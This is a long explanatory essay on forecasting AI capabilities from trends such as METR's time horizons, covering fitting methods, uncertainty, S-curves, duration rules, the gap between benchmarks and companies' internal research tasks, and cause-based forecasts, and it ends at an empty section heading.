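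### What to measure, and on what scale

To extend a trend, a forecaster has to choose a quantity, a scale, a period of past data and a way of fitting the line, and then estimate how far off the result may be.

The quantity whose trend is being extended should mean the same thing at the end of the period as at the start. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), a study of falling technology costs, gives the cost of a kilowatt-hour of electricity as a fairly good example. The price of a television set is a bad example because the sets have improved so much.

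Time horizons are an attempt at such a stable unit. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, which would take a person anything from a second to more than 20 hours, and records how often it succeeds. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the curve that it fits to the results, which is equivalent to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

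A time horizon has no upper limit and has grown by multiplication, so it belongs on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling covers the same distance and steady doubling makes a straight line. If the horizon is H today and doubles every d days, then after t days it will be:

H × 2^(t/d)

This doesn't work for a test score, because a score of 60% can't double. The usual solution is to convert the score p, written as a fraction, to log-odds:

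log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Going from 2% to 4% changes the odds from 2:98 to 4:96, which multiplies them by 2.04. Multiplying the odds by the same amount takes a model from 10% to about 18.5%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to only 95%. Treating these steps as equal is reasonable if the tasks in a test vary in difficulty. A small improvement in ability then changes few results when nearly all the tasks are still too hard or already easy, and many results in between.

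The log-odds scale puts the highest possible score at 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, faulty tests may have limited even a perfect system to about 84%, so a forecaster should have measured the distance to 84% instead. The scale also can't make up for a lack of data. The best MATH score rose from 6.9% when the Hypermind contest opened to 50.3% in June 2022. Another rise of the same size in log-odds would have brought it to 93% by June 2023, but it reached only 69.6%.

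Equal steps on the logarithmic scale may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that the systems have nearly as much trouble with tasks that take people 2 minutes as with those that take 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

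GPT-4 was in that easy stretch, so some of the apparent acceleration during 2024 may come from the scale. The scale can't explain much of the growth after February 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a one-hour horizon.

### Fitting the line

Many people forecast by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all past results and extending it. If the latest result is well above the line, this method implies that progress will fall back to the old path. The alternative is to start from the latest result and extend the trend from there at the average past rate. Farmer and Lafond found this more accurate on average, especially for short-range forecasts.

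The average rate depends only on the first and last results in the period, so an error in either one causes an error in the forecast. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The measured trend became steeper even though the models had not changed.

On *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, METR reports that an exponential fitted the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and also better than a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and later levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. Without a slowdown, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where the curve would level off. The exponential's good fit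 is therefore weak evidence that growth will never level off.

### A worked forecast from early 2025

When METR introduced time horizons in March 2025, it reported that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the original report also noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but that estimate rested on only six data points. A forecaster could have considered both rates at the time.

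From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release to Claude Opus 4.6's was 346 days. Starting from 60 minutes, the formula gives:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 346 days | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (213 days) | 1.62 | 3.1 hours |
| 4 months (122 days) | 2.84 | 7.1 hours |
| 89 days | 3.89 | 14.8 hours |

METR measured a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The forecast based on the 89-day doubling time is closest in proportion, but nobody could have made it at the time, because METR calculated that doubling time in January 2026, partly from models released after February 2025. Of the two doubling times available in March 2025, four months gave a much closer forecast, but it was still too low.

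An earlier check favours the four-month rate more clearly. In November 2025, nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at 5.3 hours. The four-month rate gives 4.8 hours for that date, and the seven-month rate gives 2.4 hours.

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its ability ended (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR used only its unpublished tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly what the four-month rate gives. METR attributes the difference mostly to a few machine-learning research tasks, on which the model's high scores seem legitimate.

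The interval from 5 to 66 hours excludes the slow forecast of 3.1 hours. The evidence against that forecast may be weaker than it looks, though, because the starting figure of 60 minutes was also uncertain, with an interval from 32 to 106 minutes.

METR also changed its methods. In January 2026 it expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate rose only from 56 to 60 minutes with the new tasks, so the starting point of the forecast hardly changed. In March METR corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A forecasting question that depends on these measurements should name the version of the test that will resolve it.

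### Whether to trust the recent trend

The January 2026 revision shows how much the growth rate depends on the period and the set of tasks:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the revised figure for the whole period uses those models' old scores. On either set of tasks, growth is faster when the period starts later.

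Epoch AI dates the acceleration to about the same time, using a broader measure. Its Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, and *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The two measurements are not fully independent because they cover many of the same models, but Epoch AI's index doesn't rely on METR's estimates of how long people take to complete tasks. The acceleration is therefore unlikely to be only a quirk of METR's tests.

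The size of the acceleration is much less certain. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the best models' time horizons fell for much of 2025. Of the 31 tasks in the revised suite that take people eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that the trend is visible over several years but not over short periods, because the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially even though Sonnet was released 15 months later and is obviously better. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the method's main authors, agrees that many people overstate the method's precision.

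Measuring these horizons has since become even harder. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

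People who relied on the long trend fell behind. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made forecasts early in 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. As she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, she already thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative.

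There was also a reasonable argument against relying on the fast rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already spending a large share of their computing on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. They had been increasing that share rapidly. The prediction may still come true, but the results of early 2026 showed no sign of a slowdown.

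A later dispute about Anthropic depended on the same choice of period. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that, on Anthropic's index of benchmark results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period began in March 2024, so it included most of the faster growth that Epoch AI found. But METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case even a normal rate afterwards would look like an acceleration.

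The answer also depends on which models count. The writer Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR included additional internal models. He concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. Outsiders can't settle this themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

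In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading models. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the gain. If so, a forecaster who extends the fast trend is also betting that spending will keep growing as quickly.

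### How trends in other technologies have held up

Farmer and Lafond tested trend extrapolation on a much longer record than AI has. Their model is a random walk with drift. The logarithm of a technology's cost, y, changes each year by an average amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock

To forecast τ years ahead, they start from the latest cost and add τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. If the shocks are independent and have standard deviation K, then:

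variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ arises because the yearly shocks accumulate. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated growth rate, which is an average of m yearly changes and so has variance K²/m. The forecast repeats this error every year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large. When K is also estimated from the same few years, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3).

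Under the formula, six years of data give a variance of 1.17 K² one year ahead and 4.5 K² three years ahead. Two years of data give 1.5 K² and 7.5 K². Using only the last two years therefore makes next year's forecast a little less precise and a forecast for 2029 much less precise. A forecaster should use the shorter period only if she believes the growth rate has really changed.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many chemicals. For each past year, they forecast later costs using only the cost changes of the previous five years, then compared the forecasts with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with τ roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if the shocks were independent.

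In practice, good years tended to follow good years, and bad years tended to follow bad ones. The model matched the errors well once it allowed for this, although the strength of the effect was chosen to produce that match. For solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year, the adjusted model gave a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Treating each year's shock as independent would have put the chance at only about 1%.

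Forecasts also improved with longer periods of data, up to 16 years, the longest period that could be tested properly. This is the best evidence for trusting a long trend over a recent one, and it holds even though some of the technologies clearly changed pace. AI forecasters can't fully follow the advice to use long trends, because METR's series begins only in 2019.

The test makes trends look somewhat more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. They chose which to drop using the complete data, which a forecaster in the past wouldn't have had. Even for the technologies they kept, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to overestimate progress.

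They also found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks. K is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly increase in the natural logarithm of performance. For horizons that double every seven months, that increase is 1.19, so K would be about 0.92. With six years of data, the forecast for February 2026 then has a median of 3.1 hours and an 80% interval from just under 1 hour to about 10.6 hours. The 12-hour result falls at the 92nd percentile, which is surprising but not very strange.

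This comparison is loose because it applies a pattern in costs to a measure of ability, and because no technology in the data improved as fast as time horizons have. Still, it suggests that a forecaster who extended the seven-month trend in early 2025 could have used a sound method and been unlucky, provided she gave an interval this wide.

### Giving weight to both rates

A forecaster who can't decide between the long trend and the recent one can average their growth rates. Averaging their doubling times would give too much weight to the slow trend. The midpoint of seven months and four months is 5.5 months, but the average growth rate corresponds to a doubling every 5.1 months. This raises the forecast for February 2026 from 4.2 hours to 4.7.

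She believes that either the old rate of horizon growth will return or the new one will last. Even the correct average, a doubling every 5.1 months, leaves this out. Over two years, a one-hour horizon grows to about 11 hours at the slow rate and 64 hours at the fast rate. The average rate gives 26 hours, which neither hypothesis makes especially likely.

Suppose she gives each rate a 50% chance and allows for error around each trend with a standard deviation of a factor of two. The chance that the horizon passes 60 hours is then under 1% if growth returns to the slow rate and 54% if the fast rate lasts, or 27% overall. If she instead uses a single average trend with the same allowance for error, the chance is only 12%. Keeping both rates in the forecast more than doubles the probability she gives to the result most likely to surprise her.

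The weight each rate deserves depends on how long the recent trend has lasted and whether other measurements agree with it. In March 2025 the evidence for the four-month rate came from six models on one set of tasks, and giving the two rates equal weight would have been defensible. By January 2026 the faster growth had lasted about two years and had also appeared in Epoch AI's index. It then made sense to give the faster rate most of the weight in forecasts a year ahead, but less in forecasts five years ahead, because the growth would have to last much longer.

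### Schrittwieser's forecast

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published an extrapolation of this kind in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He thought people were dismissing AI progress despite years of steady exponential growth. He extended METR's trend and predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

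The best model METR had measured by then was GPT-5, released that August, with a horizon of 2.3 hours on the original tasks. If horizons kept doubling every seven months, they would reach eight hours in about a year, so Schrittwieser was forecasting progress only slightly faster than the long trend.

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, about four months before his date. On the private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 fell just short, but Claude Mythos Preview was well past eight hours by May. His prediction was right as a forecast of the 50% horizon, though a little too cautious.

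His wording implied more than that, because a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours fails about half the time on tasks of that length. Naam gives Mythos a horizon of about 4 hours at 80% success. METR also warns against reading a time horizon as how long a system can work alone. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much everyday work. Schrittwieser also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026, a prediction that is harder to judge from any single trend.

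## When a trend stops or measures the wrong thing

A forecaster can read past data correctly, extend the right quantity on the right scale, and still be wrong. Growth may slow soon after she makes her forecast. Or the number she tracks may keep growing while what she wants to predict, such as how much work AI systems can take over, grows more slowly.

### The S-curve argument

Nothing grows exponentially forever. In an epidemic, total cases multiply while almost everyone can still catch the disease, then level off as fewer people are left to infect, forming an S-curve, or sigmoid. Sceptics often point out that AI progress could level off in the same way before it gets as far as people hope or fear.

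Alexander replied in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that this is true but gives no reason to expect the bend soon. He collected cases in which forecasters had predicted a bend too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and they kept falling at the same pace. The World Energy Outlook made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted several curves to METR's time horizons and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released was above their curve.

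Alexander chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often people correctly predict that a trend will bend. He also describes a trend that did stop, the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engines and then stayed at about 3,500 km/h because no country wanted to pay for the next generation.

### Why early data can't locate the ceiling

On the standard S-curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has already reached:

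current growth rate = k × (1 − y/L)

Here k is the initial growth rate, y is the current level and L is the ceiling. A quantity at 10% of its ceiling still grows at 90% of its initial rate, and by half its ceiling it grows at half its initial rate.

Suppose a forecaster estimates that growth is now at 90% of its original rate, give or take ten percentage points. Her central estimate implies a ceiling of ten times the current level. If the true figure is 80%, the ceiling is five times the current level, and if it is 100%, there is no sign of a ceiling. Estimates of AI growth are much less precise, since METR's doubling time changes by more than a factor of two depending on the period chosen.

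The table shows three simulated quantities that start at 1 and at first double every year:

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 16 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 72 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

After four years the lowest value is only 13% below the highest, but after ten years the highest is eleven times the lowest. The forecaster also wouldn't know the exact doubling time, and an exponential that doubles every 12.6 months stays within 4% of the first S-curve throughout the first four years. Small measurement errors would therefore hide a ceiling only seven times the current level.

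### How long a trend is likely to last

A forecaster who can't tell from the data when a trend will bend can still use the trend's age. Alexander assumes by default that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In his example, a visitor who knows only that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago should expect another eruption fairly soon, but if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, she would have to be extraordinarily lucky to see one in the next hour.

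The argument assumes that the forecaster is looking at a random moment in the trend's life. She is then as likely to be in the first half as in the second, and in the first half at least as much time remains as has passed. More generally, for a trend that has lasted T years:

chance that it lasts at least x more years = T / (T + x)

Alexander dates the present era of AI to 2019, so T is about seven years. That gives an even chance of seven more years and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. The 80% interval for the remaining time runs from about nine months to 63 years, so the rule excludes very little. (Alexander says seven more years "on average", but under this formula seven is the median and the average is infinite.)

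The result also depends on when the trend began. Alexander's version of the rule counts from the last change, and AI progress sped up in 2024. T for the faster growth rate is only about two and a half years, so the chance that this rate ends within two years is 44%. A forecaster who uses the 22% figure to defend the faster rate has chosen the wrong starting date. A trend can also end by speeding up, as the previous one did.

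The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to ask how long a trend will last when it has just become famous or just begun to look shaky. Famous trends like Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a computer chip, tell us little about typical trends, because people remember them for lasting. Moore's law held for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. When it was ten years old, the duration rule would have given it a 20% chance of lasting that long.

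### When a known limit should replace the rule

The duration rule is for people who know nothing about what drives the trend. Someone who knows of a limit can calculate when growth will reach it:

time until the limit = doubling time × log₂(limit / current level)

Suppose the cost of the largest training run doubles every eight months and no company will pay more than 16 times the current cost. Spending can then double four more times, which takes 32 months. If the true limit is twice as high, the trend stops only eight months later. A rough estimate of the limit can therefore give a fairly good estimate of when the trend will stop, whereas fitting an S-curve to early data gives almost no information about the limit or the date.

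Limits on the measured quantity itself, such as the highest possible score on a benchmark, should always override the duration rule.

Financial limits are less decisive because spending is only one source of progress. If half of the growth comes from higher spending and half from better methods, holding spending constant would make each doubling take twice as long, but it wouldn't stop the trend. Limits on data are weaker still. Alexander notes that researchers have kept finding new ways to generate training data, though nobody knows how long they can continue. Aircraft engineers got past a limit in much the same way when they moved from propellers to jets.

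According to Alexander, forecasters who model data centres and other inputs think developers can keep scaling at the current rate for another few years. He thinks anyone who predicts an earlier stop should explain either what is wrong with those models or why the duration rule doesn't apply. That seems fair, but someone who is certain that growth will continue for another ten years should also explain why the rule doesn't apply, because under it a seven-year-old trend has only a 41% chance of lasting that long.

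### Naam's comparison with real work

A trend can also continue and still mislead. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compared AI benchmarks with AI companies' data on their own research, using 80% time horizons.

For the benchmark estimates, he started from METR's chart, which stops at Claude Mythos Preview. He estimated the horizons of later models from their scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, where each doubling of the 80% horizon has come with a gain of about five points. For real work, he used figures that OpenAI and Google had published on tasks inside the companies, and found an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

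Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in agents' tools. He also expected some gap, since METR had estimated that a specialist might finish a task up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people it timed. But he argues that the gap is much larger than that and is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

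OpenAI's own posts allow a partial check. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) explained that it had used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded, grouped tasks by estimated human working time, and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Then OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), from November, gave success rates for two groups of tasks. The last two rows below come from fitting METR's success curve to those rates, with typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

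| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes supports Naam's estimate, although the exact match is partly luck, because his estimate includes an upward adjustment that this calculation leaves out. The growth rates are more surprising. The implied 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double, which supports Naam, but the 50% horizon doubles about every five months. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, or one doubling every 4.3 months at five points per doubling. At 50% success, then, progress on real tasks inside OpenAI has nearly kept pace with the benchmarks.

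The 80% estimate is also fragile, because it requires extending the curve far below the task lengths in the two groups. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time would be under eight months, while the 50% horizon would barely change. Naam's finding of slow growth doesn't depend on this calculation, because OpenAI also charted shorter tasks, which give a better estimate of the 80% horizon.

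Even so, slow growth at 80% may be due more to the requests than to the agents. Suppose one request in ten is impossible, however short it is. An agent then has to succeed on 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. If more than one in five were impossible, no improvement in the agent would get it to 80%. Impossible requests matter much less at 50%. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, and he says that uncertainty about it doesn't change his overall conclusions much. The adjustment still needs checking more than any other part of his argument, because the claim of a growing gap is much weaker at 50%.

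### Whether the two kinds of task are comparable

METR and OpenAI may assign different lengths to the same piece of work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, timed people who knew the field but had no context for the particular task. A change to familiar code that an OpenAI researcher gives to an agent might take the researcher 20 minutes but one of METR's testers three hours. If METR's tenfold figure is right, the gap at OpenAI shrinks from 33 times to about three, which is less than two doublings. But ten is the top of METR's range, so the remaining gap is probably larger.

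Agents' average success rate can also change because the mix of tasks inside a company changes. OpenAI warned that part of the rise in success may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If researchers went from an even split between these two to 30% monitoring and 70% coding, average success would fall from 52% to 41% without any change in the agents. A shift toward monitoring would make the same agents appear to improve.

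TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives more of OpenAI's averages for August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These figures differ so much that a single internal time horizon is a rough average of very different kinds of work. Google published data for only one period, so outsiders can't calculate a growth rate for it.

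Much of the gap is probably real, though, because benchmark tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, agents don't have to deal with other agents, resources are rarely tight, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether it was done well. Developers can also train for the kinds of task on METR's chart. *How to game the METR plot* found that most of the tasks taking a few hours were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning engineering, and that OpenAI openly works on such skills.

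METR's November 2026 update included some tasks without clear-cut answers. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress remained exponential on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Much of that progress relies on reinforcement learning, which is harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to confirm.

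An earlier METR experiment compared what AI agents and people spend to make the same kind of improvement. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes them about $2,500 worth of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to do the same task. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the agents were better value than people only up to budgets of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Newer models may do better, but the pattern matches other METR tests, in which agents fell behind people as tasks became harder and budgets larger.

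OpenAI's figures suggest that real research tasks were roughly 14 months behind METR's chart. The implied 50% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks was 2.2 hours in October 2026, close to what METR originally measured for GPT-5 in August 2025. Naam's 33-fold gap at 80% is about five doublings, or about 20 months at one doubling every four months. If real work stays 14 to 20 months behind, forecasters can still use benchmark trends by moving the predicted dates later. If the gap keeps growing, as Naam believes, adding a fixed delay won't be enough.

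A 33-fold gap is also hard to interpret. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that statements about the size or speed of AI progress need a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. AI has no such scale. An agent with a nine-hour horizon isn't necessarily 33 times as capable as one with a 16-minute horizon. Forecasters should compare each figure only with others in the same unit.

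### How much reliability is enough

Naam's choice of 80% is reasonable, but the right success rate depends on what people do with the results. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that METR's chart shows nothing about the 95% or 99% reliability that much software needs. His objection holds for work that nobody checks, but when checking takes little effort, an agent that often fails can still save a lot of time.

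An agent that succeeds 46% of the time on a three-hour task can save or lose a researcher time, depending on how long its results take to check. If she needs 20 minutes to check the result and does the task herself when the agent fails, she spends about two hours on average and saves a third of her time. If checking takes an hour and a half, she loses time by using the agent. OpenAI's researchers report that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct, so the time they save varies a great deal from task to task.

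This may be why evidence about the speed of research is mixed even though time horizons on internal tasks are short. Zvi reports that METR concluded AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole. The companies may differ, or they may be measuring different things. Anthropic hasn't published task data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't tell whether its agents are more reliable or its researchers get more out of unreliable ones.

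### Better AI and a transformed world

The commentator Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world, though people often treat them as one. He thinks the first has clearly proved right, which makes it more puzzling to him that AI has caused so little disruption. He asks where the economic growth and the job losses are. A forecaster's success in predicting benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that she is right about the economy.

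METR was similarly cautious when it introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It acknowledged that capabilities were rising very rapidly in some sense but that the connection to real-world impact was unclear. Agents at the time couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's.

Self-driving cars are an earlier example of rapid progress followed by a long delay before wide use. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, written 16 years after a promising 2007 contest, described cars that had travelled millions of miles without a driver but were still not ready for general use. Engineers discovered many of the difficulties only once the cars were on real roads, where pranksters disabled them by putting traffic cones on their hoods and one car drove into wet concrete. The essay argued from this history that AGI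 was probably decades away. It also warned that AI might master particular tasks unexpectedly quickly, and that warning has held up well.

The link between benchmarks and real-world outcomes can also be stronger than expected. The AI Digest respondents predicted benchmark results fairly well, but they greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. No single correction, such as discounting every benchmark, would have fixed both errors.

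### Forecasting the measure and the link separately

It is therefore better to make two forecasts, one of the measure and one of how the measure relates to the outcome, and to give each its own error. If the outcome equals the measure divided by some gap, the two errors combine on a logarithmic scale:

variance of log outcome = variance of log measure + variance of log gap

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks in October 2027. She starts from Naam's benchmark-based estimate of about nine hours and assumes a doubling every 4.3 months, which gives 61 hours. She allows a standard deviation of a factor of two. The gap is currently 33 but may be growing, so she takes a median of 50, with a standard deviation of a factor of 2.5.

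Her median is 61 hours divided by 50, or about 73 minutes, and her 80% interval runs from 17 minutes to just over five hours. Nearly two-thirds of the variance comes from the gap. If she had treated the benchmark as the outcome, she would have predicted 61 hours, with an interval from 25 to 148 hours that doesn't overlap with the first.

The formula assumes that the two errors are independent. They probably aren't, because developers who train for the benchmark both raise the score and widen the gap. If so, when a benchmark score exceeds her forecast by some percentage, she should raise her forecast for real work by a smaller percentage.

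A forecast about economic growth also requires estimating how much the tasks AI completes speed up work and how much faster work raises output, and there is much less data on either. Each estimate adds error, so a forecaster who gives a narrow interval for next year's benchmark score may still need a very wide one for the effect on GDP.

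## Forecasting from causes

Extending a trend requires a quantity that has already begun to change. On a new benchmark where every AI system scores zero, a forecaster has no growth rate to measure and can't calculate the log-odds.

A score of zero can also hide large improvements. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, and the best system has a 2% chance of solving each one, up from 0.02% for the previous system. The new system is a hundred times as likely to solve a given task, but it will still score zero about 36% of the time.

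An inside view can help by explaining why benchmark scores are stuck near zero. Suppose each task takes 20 steps and a single failed step ruins the attempt. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, will finish about 1% of the tasks. At 95% per step it will finish 36%, and at 99% it will finish 82%. A forecaster who can measure success on single steps can extend that trend, and she should expect the benchmark score to jump.

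### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argued that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does with some competence, but that reasoning from causes works much better for tasks that AI can't do at all or does very badly. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from these latter tasks, so he thinks people who only extrapolate will greatly underestimate AI's effects.

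His evidence is a set of failed forecasts. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human ability in 20 years, extrapolated from their answers, and concluded that human-level AI was a century or more away. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It omitted question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were among AI's most noticeable abilities by 2025.

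Another of Erdil's examples supports him less clearly. In an influential 2013 study of jobs, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers can do only what programmers can write rules for. Deep learning, in which systems learn from data, proved this wrong. Erdil treats the study as a failure of extrapolation, but Frey and Osborne were also reasoning about causes, using a mistaken theory of what makes a task easy for a computer.

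A forecast can also appear to reason from causes while assuming that AI's abilities will stay as they are. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect 20% of tasks, automation would be worth paying for on 23% of those, and it would cut the cost of the automated tasks by 15%. Together these figures imply a productivity gain of about 0.8%. Erdil finds this reasonable for a technology that is only a better version of today's language models. But the 20% describes what such models could do when Acemoglu made his estimate, and if they became able to do twice as many tasks, the estimated gain would double.

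For tasks that people can do and AI can't, Erdil starts from the human brain, which proves that a solution exists. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30. Multiplying these gives about 10²⁴ operations, which should be enough to train a system with human abilities, given enough data and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Developers passed that amount around 2023, so the main thing missing is the algorithm.

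Erdil estimates that finding the algorithm will take at most 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit he derives from how much useful computation could have happened during evolution. He thinks developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ so far and will have used a thousand times as much by 2030. If they start from 10³⁰, there are 15 factors of ten left to search, and they will cover three by 2030. If the algorithm is equally likely to be in any of the 15, they have a 20% chance of finding it by then. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, though he thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers could make up for a worse algorithm by using more computation.

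Unlike a trend, this method gives a probability, but that probability depends heavily on the upper limit. If the search needed at most 10³⁶ operations, the method would give 50% instead of 20%.

Erdil uses the same reasoning to predict the order in which AI will learn tasks. Evolution gave people very efficient algorithms for seeing and moving but not for science, so he expects AI to match people at scientific reasoning first. That fits the record of AI forecasts, in which progress in mathematics mostly came sooner than people expected and progress in robotics later. But it was a fairly safe prediction by 2025, because AI was already improving quickly at mathematics.

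### Steinhardt's list of causes

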